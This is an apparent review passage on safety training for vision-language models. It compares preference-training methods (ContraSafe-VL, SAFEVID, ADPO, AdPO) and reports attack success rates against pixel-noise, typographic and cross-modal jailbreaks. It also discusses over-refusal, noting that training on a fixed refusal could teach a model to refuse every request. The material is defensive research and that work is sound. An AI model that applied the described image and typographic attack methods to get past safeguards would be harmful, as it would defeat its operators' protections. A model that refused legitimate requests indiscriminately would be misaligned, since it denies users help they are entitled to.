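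The HarmEval result is inconclusive because the test comes from the SPA-VL pipeline, whose questions often reveal the danger in their wording. A model that had become quicker to refuse alarming text would do well on it.

An ablation supports the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues dropped the human-ranked pairs and trained on the blind pairs alone, LLaVA's safety rate on MMSafe-PO was 61.09%, compared with 61.45% before training. They suggest that the blind answers are too uniform to work alone. Adding the blind pairs to the human-ranked ones does help, but this may not be because the blind answers were written without the picture. The model wrote those answers itself, whereas a different language model wrote the other rejected answers, and DPO often works better when the rejected answers resemble what the model would say. Li and colleagues use this point to explain why BPO does well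 outside its training data. A run that used the model's own answers written with the picture as the extra rejected ones would separate the two explanations.

The tests also do not measure modality cheating itself. All three count unsafe answers, so a model that refused the suitcase request even more often than before would score no worse. In a further test, Li and colleagues asked the model to pick the safer of two supplied answers. LLaVA did so for 43% of the pairs before training, 45% after DPO and 47% after BPO, all below chance. Its own answers became much safer, but its ability to recognise a safe answer did not improve as much.

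### One question, two pictures

Wu and colleagues designed ContraSafe-VL so that only the image shows whether a request is safe. Its 53,101 requests include 10,115 pairs with the same text but different images, where one request is safe and the other unsafe. The second image in mDPO is a damaged copy of the first, whereas in ContraSafe-VL it is a complete image that calls for a different answer.

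Making these pairs takes several steps, nearly all of them carried out by models:

1. A large VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, looks at a picture and some human-written examples and proposes questions.
2. The same model rates each question without the picture. Wu and colleagues discard it if the words already show a clear risk.
3. They keep questions that become unsafe with the picture, along with safe ones that a change to the picture could make dangerous.
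4. Qwen3-VL writes an editing instruction, and an image-editing model carries it out.
5. Three AI judges rate the request with each picture. A pair survives only if the majority calls one version safe and the other unsafe.

Some edits turn an unsafe picture into a safe one, and others do the reverse. Using both directions matters because editing can leave visible traces. If every safe picture were edited, a model could learn to detect those traces, a shortcut much like the style one that Deng and colleagues describe.

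Wu and colleagues' first example is a question about what someone would need to "shoot a group of people from a long distance". "Shoot" can mean photograph or fire a gun at, so a reader can't tell from the text whether to recommend equipment or refuse. For illustration, suppose that one picture shows a camera and the other a rifle. The right answer is advice about lenses for the first and a refusal for the second.

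The training loss adds the image term from mDPO to ordinary DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y^+, I) - s(y^-, I)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s(y^+, I) - s(y^+, I')\big)$$

Here $y^+$ is the chosen answer for picture $I$, $y^-$ is a rejected answer to the same request, and $I'$ is the other picture in the pair. When $I$ shows the rifle, the chosen answer is the refusal, and the image term trains the model to raise the refusal's probability more with the rifle than with the camera. When $I$ shows the camera, the chosen answer is the advice about lenses, and its probability should rise more with the camera than with the rifle.

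The table shows what the image term does with two ways of becoming more cautious, at $\beta = 0.1$:

| What training did | Refusal with the rifle (nats) | Refusal with the camera (nats) | Scaled margin | Image loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made refusal likelier everywhere | +3 | +3 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Made refusal likelier only for the rifle | +3 | −3 | 0.6 | 0.44 |

A model gains nothing from this term by being cautious with every image or helpful with every image. This is an advantage over the response term, which penalises constant caution only if the rejected answer to the camera question is a refusal. Often it won't be, because Wu and colleagues draw the rejected answer at random from eight candidates.

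They also add ordinary imitation training on the chosen answers, with a weight of 0.1. This directly raises the chosen answer's probability, so it probably has much the same effect as mDPO's anchor. The image term still has the mismatch in $Z$ because the two images differ.

### How much the picture matters in other data sets

Wu and colleagues had an AI judge rate the requests in three data sets from 1 (least safe) to 5, first as text alone and then with the picture. They counted ratings of 4 and 5 as safe.

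| Requests | Text alone | With the picture |
|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 2.79 | 2.95 |
| BeaverTails-V | 1.96 | 2.17 |
| ContraSafe-VL, safe picture | 3.84 | 4.26 |
| ContraSafe-VL, unsafe picture | 3.84 | 2.51 |

The gap for ContraSafe-VL is large partly because Wu and colleagues kept only pairs on which their judges' verdicts had flipped. The other rows are more informative. The average request in SPA-VL or BeaverTails-V already looks unsafe as text, and the picture makes it look slightly *safer*. Yet Ji and colleagues found that adding the same kind of picture led VLMs to give more harmful answers. Both results make sense if the pictures mostly weaken the model's refusals and add little danger of their own.

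### What the image pairs contributed

After training on ContraSafe-VL, the three VLMs gave harmless answers 96.89%, 96.93% and 96.35% of the time, averaged over eight benchmarks. Training on the best rival data set for each model gave scores between 0.8 and 1.4 points lower. The lead was larger on VLSBench, which concentrates on requests whose text doesn't reveal the danger. Qwen2-VL-7B reached 96.52% on it, against 92.37% with the best rival set. On JailBreaKV, a jailbreak test, ContraSafe-VL came second to another data set for two of the three models.

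This comparison changes the data and the loss together, since only the ContraSafe-VL runs used the image term. Wu and colleagues therefore ran ablations on Qwen2-VL-7B. One removed the image pairs and the image term, which left ordinary DPO. Two others kept the image term but replaced the edited picture with a random crop of 20% or 50% of the original, as in mDPO. The full method balanced safety and over-refusal better than all three, most clearly at high levels of safety.

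This ordering is expected. A crop of a harmless photograph is still harmless, so the model can't learn from it where the boundary lies. A 50% crop of a dangerous photograph may still show the dangerous object, and then the image term would train the model to refuse less when it should still refuse. But Wu and colleagues report these ablations only as points on a plot for a single model, so it is hard to say how much the image pairs help. The version without pairs may also have had fewer training examples, but that probably doesn't explain a difference in safety, because the average score rose only from 96.73 with 30,000 examples to 96.89 with all 53,101.

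None of these losses involves optimised pixel noise. A model that depends more on the picture should be harder to fool with misleading words, but an attacker who controls the pixels might also have more influence over it. The published tests of image terms don't measure that trade-off.

### Plain DPO on video

Large safety gains are possible without adding an image term to the loss, at least on common benchmarks. In *SAFEVID*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) applied the standard DPO loss to video models. They found that these models would refuse a harmful question in text but answer it when it came with a relevant video. They built 350,000 preference pairs from 12,377 videos. Three VLMs described each video, GPT-4 merged the descriptions, and Gemini 2.0 Pro used the result to write questions likely to draw an unsafe or misleading answer.

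LLaVA-NeXT-Video, which had the video, wrote the rejected answer. GPT-4 wrote the chosen answer without the video, using the text description, the question, the rejected answer and a set of safety guidelines, which called for explaining risks and suggesting alternatives instead of refusing flatly.

| Model | Test | Safe answers before (%) | Safe answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Base questions | 53.99 | 96.38 |
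| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Harder questions, rewritten by people | 46.23 | 85.94 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Base questions | 77.03 | 95.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Harder questions, rewritten by people | 59.78 | 89.78 |

Both tests come from the same pipeline as the training data, though they share no videos or questions with it. The gains carried over to still images, but less well to text-only jailbreaks. On the MM-SafetyBench questions that combine a generated picture with drawn text, LLaVA-NeXT-Video's rate of safe answers rose from 42.02% to 74.31%. On StrongReject, a set of 313 text-only jailbreaks, the same model's rate rose from 0.96% to 22.68%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 77.32% to 99.68%. The model's starting point seems to matter as much as the video data.

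Training did little harm to general ability. On MMBench-Video, a test of video understanding, LLaVA-NeXT-Video's average score rose from 0.975 to 1.11 for perception and fell from 1.14 to 0.99 for reasoning. Both models scored higher on hallucination after training, unlike LLaVA-1.5 when Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained it with plain DPO. The video data set is 35 times as large and includes questions about honesty, either of which could explain the difference.

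The unconditional preference problem is a serious possibility here because of how Wang, Song and colleagues built their pairs. In every pair, GPT-4 wrote the chosen answer and a weaker model wrote the rejected one. A model could therefore lower the loss by learning to write like GPT-4, with its warnings and safer alternatives, whatever the video showed. It would still score well on the tests, which consist of harmful questions, because the chosen answers are safe. Training another copy with the videos removed, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues did with images, would show how much of the gain depends on the videos.

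## Adding an adversary to DPO training

The data sets described so far contain images from the web, image generators or editing tools, but none optimised against the model being trained. A fixed set of such images would go out of date during training, because each update changes the model they were made to fool. Adversarial training avoids this by making new adversarial images for every update.

### The worst case as a training problem

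Researchers first developed adversarial training for image classifiers. It consists of two problems, one nested inside the other:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(I + \delta), y\big)$$

The inner problem keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed and looks for the change $\delta$ to the image $I$ that raises the loss the most. The outer problem keeps that change fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Training alternates between the two. The set $\Delta$ limits what the adversary can do:

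$$\Delta = \{\delta : I + \delta \in [0,1],\ \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

Every pixel value has to stay between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ caps the size of the change. The cap is usually on the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which means it applies to each value separately. With $\epsilon = 2/255$, a colour value of 100 on the 0 to 255 scale can move anywhere between 98 and 102. A person would hardly notice this, but a colour picture of 336 × 336 pixels has 338,688 values, and the adversary can change all of them at once.

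Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large model. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_\Delta\big(\delta^t + \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})\big)$$

The gradient shows which way to move each pixel value to raise the loss. PGD uses only its sign and moves every value by the same small amount $\eta$. The projection $\Pi_\Delta$ then pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. If the limit is 2 levels and the step is 1, a value with a consistently positive gradient reaches +2 after two steps and stays there.

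PGD finds a bad perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so a model can look robust during training because the search was weak. PGD is also slow, since each step needs a full forward and backward pass through the model.

### Two stages of ADPO

Weng and colleagues bring this idea to safety training in Adversary-aware DPO (ADPO). Each harmful request in their data has a text $x$, an image $I$, a chosen answer $y_w$ that refuses and a rejected answer $y_l$ that complies. The first stage trains a new reference model:

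1. PGD looks for the perturbation that makes the rejected answer as likely as possible, $\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, I + \delta)$.
2. The model trains to give the chosen answer even though the image carries that perturbation.
3. The model also trains on ordinary requests with clean images, so that it keeps its general abilities.

The loss for this stage adds the last two goals together:

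$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, I + \delta^*) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_u \mid x_u, I_u)$$

Here $x_u$, $I_u$ and $y_u$ are the text, image and correct answer of an ordinary request, and $\alpha$ sets how much ordinary requests count. Its value ranges from 0.4 for InternVL2-8B to 3 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 30 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Weng and colleagues plotted the attack success rate and the share of harmless MM-Vet questions that the model wrongly treated as harmful, and chose the value of $\alpha$ where the two curves cross. MM-Vet is also one of their four tests of general ability, so they tuned the method partly on a test they report.

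The second stage is DPO, with the robust model $\pi_{\text{AT}}$ as the reference and a new perturbation at each update:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, I + \delta^*)}{\pi_{\text{AT}}(y_w \mid x, I)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, I + \delta^*)}{\pi_{\text{AT}}(y_l \mid x, I)}\right)$$

Weng and colleagues also tested each change to DPO on its own. AR-DPO uses only the robust reference, and AT-DPO uses only the perturbed loss.

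| Method | Reference model | Image for the model in training | Image for the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Original | Clean | Clean |
| AR-DPO | Adversarially trained | Clean | Clean |
| AT-DPO | Original | Perturbed | Clean |
| ADPO | Adversarially trained | Perturbed | Clean |

The full method brought attack success close to zero on most of their tests.

### What a perturbation does to the loss

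The earlier worked example of DPO had a chosen answer 2 nats likelier than under the reference and a rejected answer 3 nats less likely, a margin of +5. Suppose that a perturbation leaves the chosen answer 1 nat less likely than under the reference and the rejected answer 4 nats likelier. The margin is now −5. At $\beta = 0.1$ this gives:

| Image | Margin (nats) | Scaled margin | Implied probability | Loss | Gradient weight |
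|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Perturbed | −5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

The gradient weight is one minus the implied probability, so the pair gets about 1.6 times as much weight with the perturbed image as with the clean one. Ordinary DPO would treat this pair as partly learned and give relatively more weight to others. The perturbation raises the loss because the model's preference for refusing depends on the exact pixels.

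This reweighting depends heavily on $\beta$. Weng and colleagues used 0.1 for most models, but 0.01 for AR-DPO and ADPO on LLaVA-1.5. At 0.01, the same 10-nat swing raises the loss only from 0.67 to 0.72 and the weight from 0.49 to 0.51. The perturbation still affects training because the gradient is computed on the attacked image, but hard pairs get almost no extra weight.

### The search does not maximise the DPO loss

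In a strict min-max problem, the adversary raises the same loss that training lowers. ADPO departs from this, because its search only raises the probability of the rejected answer. The DPO loss depends on both answers. The reference model's terms don't change with $\delta$, so the perturbation that maximises the DPO loss is the one that maximises

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, I + \delta) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, I + \delta)$$

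ADPO's search looks for the perturbation that most raises the likelihood of the rejected answer, and ignores the effect on the chosen answer. Suppose the clean margin is +5 and two perturbations are available. The first raises the log-likelihood of the rejected answer by 6 nats and that of the chosen answer by 3, giving a margin of +2 and a loss of 0.60. The second raises the log-likelihood of the rejected answer by 4 nats and lowers that of the chosen answer by 6, giving a margin of −5 and a loss of 0.97. ADPO's search would select the first, although the second reduces the margin more.

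The gap is probably smaller in practice, because a refusal that opens with "Sorry" and a harmful answer that opens with "Sure" compete for probability at the first token. If the model refuses most of the time, a perturbation can't make "Sure" likely without making "Sorry" less likely. ADPO's target is also closer to the harmful answer an attacker wants. Weng and colleagues don't compare the two searches, so the effect of the missing term is unknown.

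Other work does maximise the DPO loss itself, but over data instead of pixels. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a version of DPO for text models in which the adversary shifts the training distribution towards preference examples with high loss, while staying within a set distance of the original data. This protects against changes in who is asking or what they prefer, but does not directly address pixel noise.

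### The reference model only sees clean images

In ADPO and AT-DPO, the model being trained receives the perturbed image and the reference model receives the clean one. Ordinary DPO starts with a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, because the two models are identical and receive the same image. AT-DPO also starts with identical models, but its initial loss can differ because their images do. If the first perturbation makes the rejected answer 4 nats more likely and the chosen answer 1 nat less likely, the loss is 0.97 before any training, with $\beta = 0.1$.

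A later fall to 0.69 would mean that the model under attack prefers refusing as strongly as the reference does with a clean image. For AT-DPO the reference is the original VLM, which may have only a weak preference for refusing even on clean images. So part of the fall in AT-DPO's loss only undoes the damage from the perturbation, and the loss curves of DPO and AT-DPO aren't comparable.

In ADPO, the trained model gets the perturbed image and the reference model gets the clean one, but each model gets the same image for both answers in a pair. The factor $Z$ therefore still cancels, which avoids the mathematical problem that Deng and colleagues found in mDPO's image term. In effect, the loss uses the reference's answers to the clean image as the standard for the attacked one, which is sensible because the noise doesn't change the request.

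Weng and colleagues justify the robust reference as a reliable benchmark when inputs are malicious, but neither AR-DPO nor ADPO gives it an attacked image during DPO, so its resistance to perturbations can't enter the loss directly. AR-DPO doesn't perturb any images during DPO, yet it resisted attacked images far better than plain DPO on LLaVA-1.5. The simplest explanation is that the trained model starts as a copy of the robust reference and inherits its resistance, though Weng and colleagues don't say which weights training starts from. If this explanation is right, much of ADPO's robustness comes from the first stage, which is supervised adversarial training with no preference pairs in its loss.

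If the reference model already gives the refusal a probability of 0.9, DPO can raise the refusal's log-probability by at most 0.11 nats. Nearly all of the margin must therefore come from making the harmful answer less likely. At $\beta = 0.01$, an implied preference probability of 0.9 requires a margin of 220 nats, so training keeps lowering the harmful answer's probability for a long time.

### Adversarial training without a reference

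To test whether DPO helps, Weng and colleagues ran a baseline with the same kind of perturbation but no reference model. Its loss is the difference above, $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, I + \delta) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, I + \delta)$. ADPO was more robust overall. They explain that the baseline can lower its loss by making all outputs improbable, which destabilises training and worsens the answers.

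They blame the chosen-answer term, but that term can't fall below zero. The rejected-answer term is the more likely cause, because it can fall without limit as that answer's probability approaches zero. DPO limits this through its gradient weight, which Rafailov and colleagues identified as the safeguard against degeneration. The reference model determines when that weight starts to shrink.

### How hard the adversary searches

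Weng and colleagues don't give the limit $\epsilon$ or the number of PGD steps, which together determine how strong their training adversary was. Their timings allow a guess at the number of steps. On LLaVA-1.5, an update took 45 seconds with DPO and 227 with ADPO. On Qwen2-VL, it took 84 and 396 seconds. A PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass for one answer. A DPO update needs those for two answers, plus two forward passes through the reference model. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, a PGD step takes about three-eighths as long as a DPO update, and the extra time would be enough for about ten steps on either model.

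AT-DPO may not need all ten PGD steps. Weng and colleagues also trained with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. MMPGDBlank, the attack that computes a fresh image for each request, succeeded 1 to 7 percentage points more often against the FGSM version than the PGD version on three of four models, but less often on LLaVA-1.5 (4.0% instead of 8.5%). The test used 200 requests, too few to be sure of any of these differences. Weng and colleagues chose PGD because earlier research had found that classifiers trained with it resist a wider range of attacks.

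Adding the adversary also lowered the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-VL when Weng and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO, a preference loss that uses a squared error instead of the log-sigmoid.

### Perturbing activations instead of pixels

Noise in the image can't imitate an attack in the text. Searching for adversarial words is slow, and Weng and colleagues cite earlier work in which it gave poor results. Their alternative is to perturb the model's internal activations, where text and image have already become the same kind of numbers. They split the model into a part $h$ that computes activations from the request and a part $g$ that turns them into an answer, and search for

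$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \log g\big(y_l \mid h(x, I) + \delta\big)$$

The rest of the training stays the same. All three methods (AR-DPO, AT-DPO and ADPO) have a version that applies these perturbations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of the language model.

Perturbing activations instead of pixels was meant to cover more attacks, but the results were disappointing. On LLaVA-1.5 the full method did about as well with either kind of perturbation, but AT-DPO did much worse with perturbed activations, with MMPGDBlank succeeding 31.5% of the time instead of 8.5%. On LLaVA-1.6 the full method also did worse with perturbed activations. In the preprint, Weng and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to particular activation patterns. In the published version, they suggest that perturbing activations covers less of what real attackers do than perturbing pixels, and that the search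 for perturbations may get stuck on poor solutions. They did not test any of these explanations.

### Two hundred pairs and one refusal

ADPO's safety data are tiny beside the 100,788 samples of SPA-VL. Weng and colleagues assembled 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviours:

| Source | Requests |
|---|---|
| HarmBench's multimodal set, each with its own image | 80 |
| HarmBench's text prompts, paired with blank images | 40 |
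| HarmBench's text prompts, turned into typographic or generated images | 80 |

Another 500 samples from LLaVA's own instruction data supply the ordinary requests. The mixture covers several attack families, including typographic and generated images, before the search adds any noise. ADPO's results on new examples of those kinds therefore don't show how well it works against a type of attack it wasn't trained on.

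If the DPO stage runs only on the harmful requests, a batch size of 64 gives about four updates per pass through the data. Ten passes of AT-DPO on LLaVA-1.5 would then take about 40 updates, and five passes of ADPO about 20. Zhang and colleagues needed more than 600 updates to get most of their gain with SPA-VL. The difference makes sense if the model has much less to learn in AT-DPO and ADPO.

In most of the experiments, the model had very little to learn from the chosen answers. The preprint called these answers "human-preferred" without saying who wrote or chose them. In the published version, Weng and colleagues state that in most runs the chosen answer was always "Sorry, I can't do that." For a variant called ADPO-CoT, meant to reduce unnecessary refusals, GPT-4o wrote chosen answers that give reasons for declining. Weng and colleagues don't explain where the rejected answers came from.

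No person or model compared two answers to produce these pairs, so ADPO uses neither human nor AI feedback as the earlier sections describe them, even though GPT-4o wrote half of each pair in the CoT variant. It can't help settle which kind of label works better. A fixed refusal also makes the unconditional preference problem as severe as it can be, because the chosen answer is the same for every image and question. The model could lower the DPO loss by learning to give that refusal to every request. Only the ordinary requests in the first stage clearly work against this, since the ADPO loss has no term for them.

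### AdPO trains the image encoder

*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) is a different method from ADPO, despite the nearly identical name. It trains a VLM to describe an attacked picture correctly, whereas ADPO trains a VLM to refuse harmful requests. AdPO's training data contain no harmful requests or refusals.

The adversary in AdPO doesn't need a question or an answer. It looks for a perturbation that moves the image encoder's features as far as possible from the features of the clean image:

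$$I_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|I' - I\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(I') - \phi_{\text{org}}(I)\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder being trained and $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original one. The model then describes both images in response to one of 18 prompts, such as "What does the image show?". Its description of the clean image becomes the chosen answer $y_w$, and its description of the perturbed image becomes the rejected answer $y_l$. The pairs are generated during training, so they change with the model and need no labelling.

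The first part of the loss, which they call preferred image optimisation, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PIO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, I)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, I_{\text{adv}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x, I_{\text{adv}})}\right)$$

Each ratio uses the same image in its numerator and denominator, so this loss does start at 0.69. But the two answers are paired with different images, so Deng and colleagues' objection about $Z$ applies here as it does to mDPO.

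Liu, Gui and colleagues say that the rejected description need not be wrong. They argue that if the two descriptions are indistinguishable, there is no preference and the model doesn't change. That is true in ordinary DPO, where both answers respond to the same input, but not here, where the descriptions respond to different images. If the attack has no effect and the model gives the same correct description for both images, the loss still makes that description more likely for the clean image and less likely for the perturbed one. Such cases should become more common as the encoder becomes more robust.

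The second part of the loss pushes the other way, by training the model to give the clean description when it has the perturbed image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AIO}} = -\sum_{t} \mathrm{sg}(p_t) \log p_t, \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(y_w^t \mid y_w^{<t}, x, I_{\text{adv}})$$

In this formula, $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the $t$-th token of the clean description, and "sg" means training treats the weight as a constant. A token with probability 0.01 therefore has a hundredth of its usual influence. Liu, Gui and colleagues added this weighting because plain supervised training tends to overfit. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PIO}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{AIO}}$, with $\lambda = 1$.

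Training changes only the encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14. To save computation, Liu, Gui and colleagues attached it to a small, 450-million-parameter language model and trained for two epochs on ImageNet images without their labels. PGD took ten steps with $\epsilon = 2/255$. They then replaced the original encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B with the trained one, without retraining the language model.

| | ADPO | AdPO |
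|---|---|---|
| Goal | Refuse harmful requests | Describe attacked images correctly |
| Search | Raises the rejected answer's probability | Moves the encoder's features |
| Chosen answer | Fixed refusal, or one by GPT-4o | Model's description of the clean image |
| Rejected answer | Harmful answer | Model's description of the perturbed image |
| Weights trained | Small added weights (LoRA) | Image encoder |

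### AdPO against earlier robust encoders

Earlier methods also trained CLIP against perturbed images, but without a language model. TeCoA aligns the features of perturbed images with those of text, and FARE keeps the features of a perturbed image close to those of the clean one. AdvSimplex is a more recent competing method. Liu, Gui and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and attacked it on 500 images with 100 steps of APGD, a stronger form of PGD. They tested captioning on COCO, using the CIDEr score to compare the model's captions with human ones, and question answering about images on VQAv2. Higher scores are better on both.

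| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| AdvSimplex | 111.5 | 55.8 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 38.4 | 26.1 |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 | 73.6 | 52.3 | 37.6 |

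AdPO keeps nearly all of the original encoder's performance on clean images and has a clear lead on attacked ones, even at twice the perturbation size used in training. The question-answering results are more persuasive than the captioning results, because AdPO was trained on descriptions, a task similar to captioning.

AdPO's lead appeared only after the 2025 preprint, in which Liu, Gui and colleagues left the second loss term unweighted. That version scored 34.1 on VQAv2 at 2/255, slightly below FARE. The scores for TeCoA and FARE and the stated training settings are the same in both versions of the paper. Weighting the term by confidence may account for the rise from 34.1 to 52.3, but no published run isolates its effect. In the preprint's comparison of four preference losses, SimPO, which has no reference model, did worst, though by less than 2 points on attacked images.

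Liu, Gui and colleagues also ran attacks that try to make the model output a particular sentence, such as a false report of an earthquake. These succeeded in all 100 attempts against the original encoder, 4 against TeCoA, 3 against FARE and none against AdPO. The difference between FARE and AdPO could easily be due to chance.

The test closest to safety used 40 jailbreak prompts. Without added noise, attacks succeeded 14 times with the original encoder and 8 times with AdPO. With noise about eight times larger than in training, they succeeded 25 times with the original, 16 times each with TeCoA and FARE, and still 8 times with AdPO, as should happen with a robust encoder. Those 8 prompts still worked because training the encoder doesn't teach the language model to refuse. An encoder that represents attacked pictures accurately would presumably also represent harmful text drawn in a picture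 accurately, so AdPO alone is unlikely to stop typographic attacks.

### Related methods from 2026

Some newer work combines DPO with altered inputs but doesn't use ADPO's search over pixels. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) deals with harmful pictures that an attacker cuts into pieces and sends as several images. Its method, called aDPO but distinct from ADPO, adds split pictures to the preference data. Cutting up a picture doesn't change the right answer, so the method reuses the whole picture's label and no person or model needs to judge the pieces. It trains on a sample of possible cuts, which takes less compute than searching for the worst one but gives no assurance about the cuts left out. The researchers therefore also tested it on arrangements absent from training.

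*RemoteShield* (2026) applies a similar principle to satellite and aerial images. It groups a clean request with altered versions that mean the same thing, collects the model's answers to all of them, and takes the best- and worst-scoring answers as one preference pair. DPO then trains on that pair with both the clean request and a version whose text and image are both altered. ADPO's second stage trains only on perturbed images, so it might benefit from RemoteShield's pairing of clean and altered inputs, although RemoteShield does not address refusals.

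*TPO* (2026) builds a worst case into DPO for text models at several levels. It perturbs prompts as embeddings, much as ADPO's latent version perturbs activations, and it also lets the adversary flip preference labels. If the adversary can flip a label with probability up to $\rho$, the worst-case loss for a scaled margin $M$ works out as

$$\log(1 + e^{-M}) + \rho \max(M, 0)$$

For $\rho$ below one half, this loss is lowest at $M = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is 2.94 when $\rho$ is 0.05. Ordinary DPO would keep widening the margin on a pair whose label never varies. TPO stops at a limit that depends on how much the developer trusts the labels. ADPO has no such limit and assumes the refusal is always the right answer.

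## Results against attacks seen and not seen in training

A low attack success rate is stronger evidence of general robustness when the test uses a kind of attack absent from training than when it uses new images of a kind the model was trained on. Weng and colleagues don't sort ADPO's tests this way, but they describe the tests and the training data in enough detail for a reader to do so.

### Five tests, from familiar to new

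Two of the five tests, MMPGDBlank (a separate image for each request) and VisualAdv (one pattern for all), use optimised pixel noise. Both use 200 text requests from the "standard" category of HarmBench. The other three tests come from *MultiTrust* (2024), a benchmark of how trustworthy VLMs are, and need no access to the model's weights:

- The typographic test combines jailbreak prompts with harmful requests and draws one or both as text in the picture. It has 600 image-text pairs.
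- The multimodal test combines 200 FigStep samples, 168 from MM-SafetyBench and 100 HarmBench requests drawn as text.
- The cross-modal test pairs 50 typed jailbreak texts with 18 pictures each, for 900 pairs. The pictures relate to jailbreaking or refusing in general, not to the particular request. One contains the words "Sure, here is" and another "I'm sorry".

ADPO trains on 200 harmful requests, some with drawn or generated images, and a pixel search alters the images at each update. The tests therefore range from attacks very similar to those in training to fairly new ones.

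| Test | What carries the attack | How new it was to ADPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMPGDBlank | Noise computed for each request | Least new: training used the same kind of search, and some blank images |
| VisualAdv | One noise pattern for all requests | Same family, but training never used a shared pattern |
| Multimodal | Drawn text and generated pictures | Both kinds were in the training data |
| Typographic | Jailbreak prompts, partly or wholly drawn | Drawn text was in the data, but probably not jailbreak wording |
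| Cross-modal | Typed jailbreak texts | Closest to an unseen attack |

In the cross-modal test, the harmful part of the attack is typed text, but ADPO's search changes only image pixels. The attack still may not be entirely new to the model. Forty of the training requests are HarmBench prompts written for adversarial training, and it isn't clear whether any contain jailbreak wording.

### Overlap between training and test requests

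Even a new kind of attack is a weaker test if the model has already learned to refuse the same request. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) divides its 510 harmful behaviours into 100 for validation and 410 for testing, and bars developers from tuning a defence on the test behaviours or on others that mean the same thing.

Weng and colleagues took 80 of their training requests from HarmBench's 110 multimodal behaviours. If the validation set covers the categories evenly, it contains only about 22 of these, so most of the 80 probably came from the test set. That would break the rule against training on the test set, but it doesn't directly affect the pixel tests, which use the 200 standard behaviours, a separate category.

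The other 120 training requests come from HarmBench's adversarial-training prompts. Weng and colleagues don't report checking whether these overlap with the standard behaviours. *MultiTrust* also samples some of its requests from HarmBench, so all five tests may overlap with the training requests.

Any overlap would probably affect the absolute rates more than the ranking of the methods, because plain DPO and ADPO presumably used the same 200 requests and would both benefit.

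### Pixel noise

The tables below give attack success rates in percent, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. AR-DPO (robust reference only) and AT-DPO (perturbed loss only) each use only one half of ADPO, and ADPO-CoT is ADPO with reasoned refusals.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMPGDBlank | VisualAdv | Multimodal | Typographic | Cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 84.0 | 64.5 | 55.1 | 22.2 | 42.0 |
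| Supervised tuning | 76.0 | 19.0 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 27.1 |
| DPO | 33.0 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.7 | 9.6 |
| AT-DPO | 8.5 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 9.1 |
| AR-DPO | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| ADPO | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| ADPO-CoT | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |

| LLaVA-1.6-7B | MMPGDBlank | VisualAdv | Multimodal | Typographic | Cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 48.5 | 33.5 | 58.3 | 8.5 | 56.2 |
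| Supervised tuning | 22.5 | 6.5 | 25.4 | 2.0 | 34.2 |
| DPO | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 27.1 |
| AT-DPO | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 21.3 |
| AR-DPO | 8.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| ADPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| ADPO-CoT | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.4 |

Some of the LLaVA-1.6 figures appear only in Weng and colleagues' preprint. The published paper gives ADPO's MMPGDBlank rate on that model as 0.0% in one table and 0.5% in another, a difference of one answer in 200.

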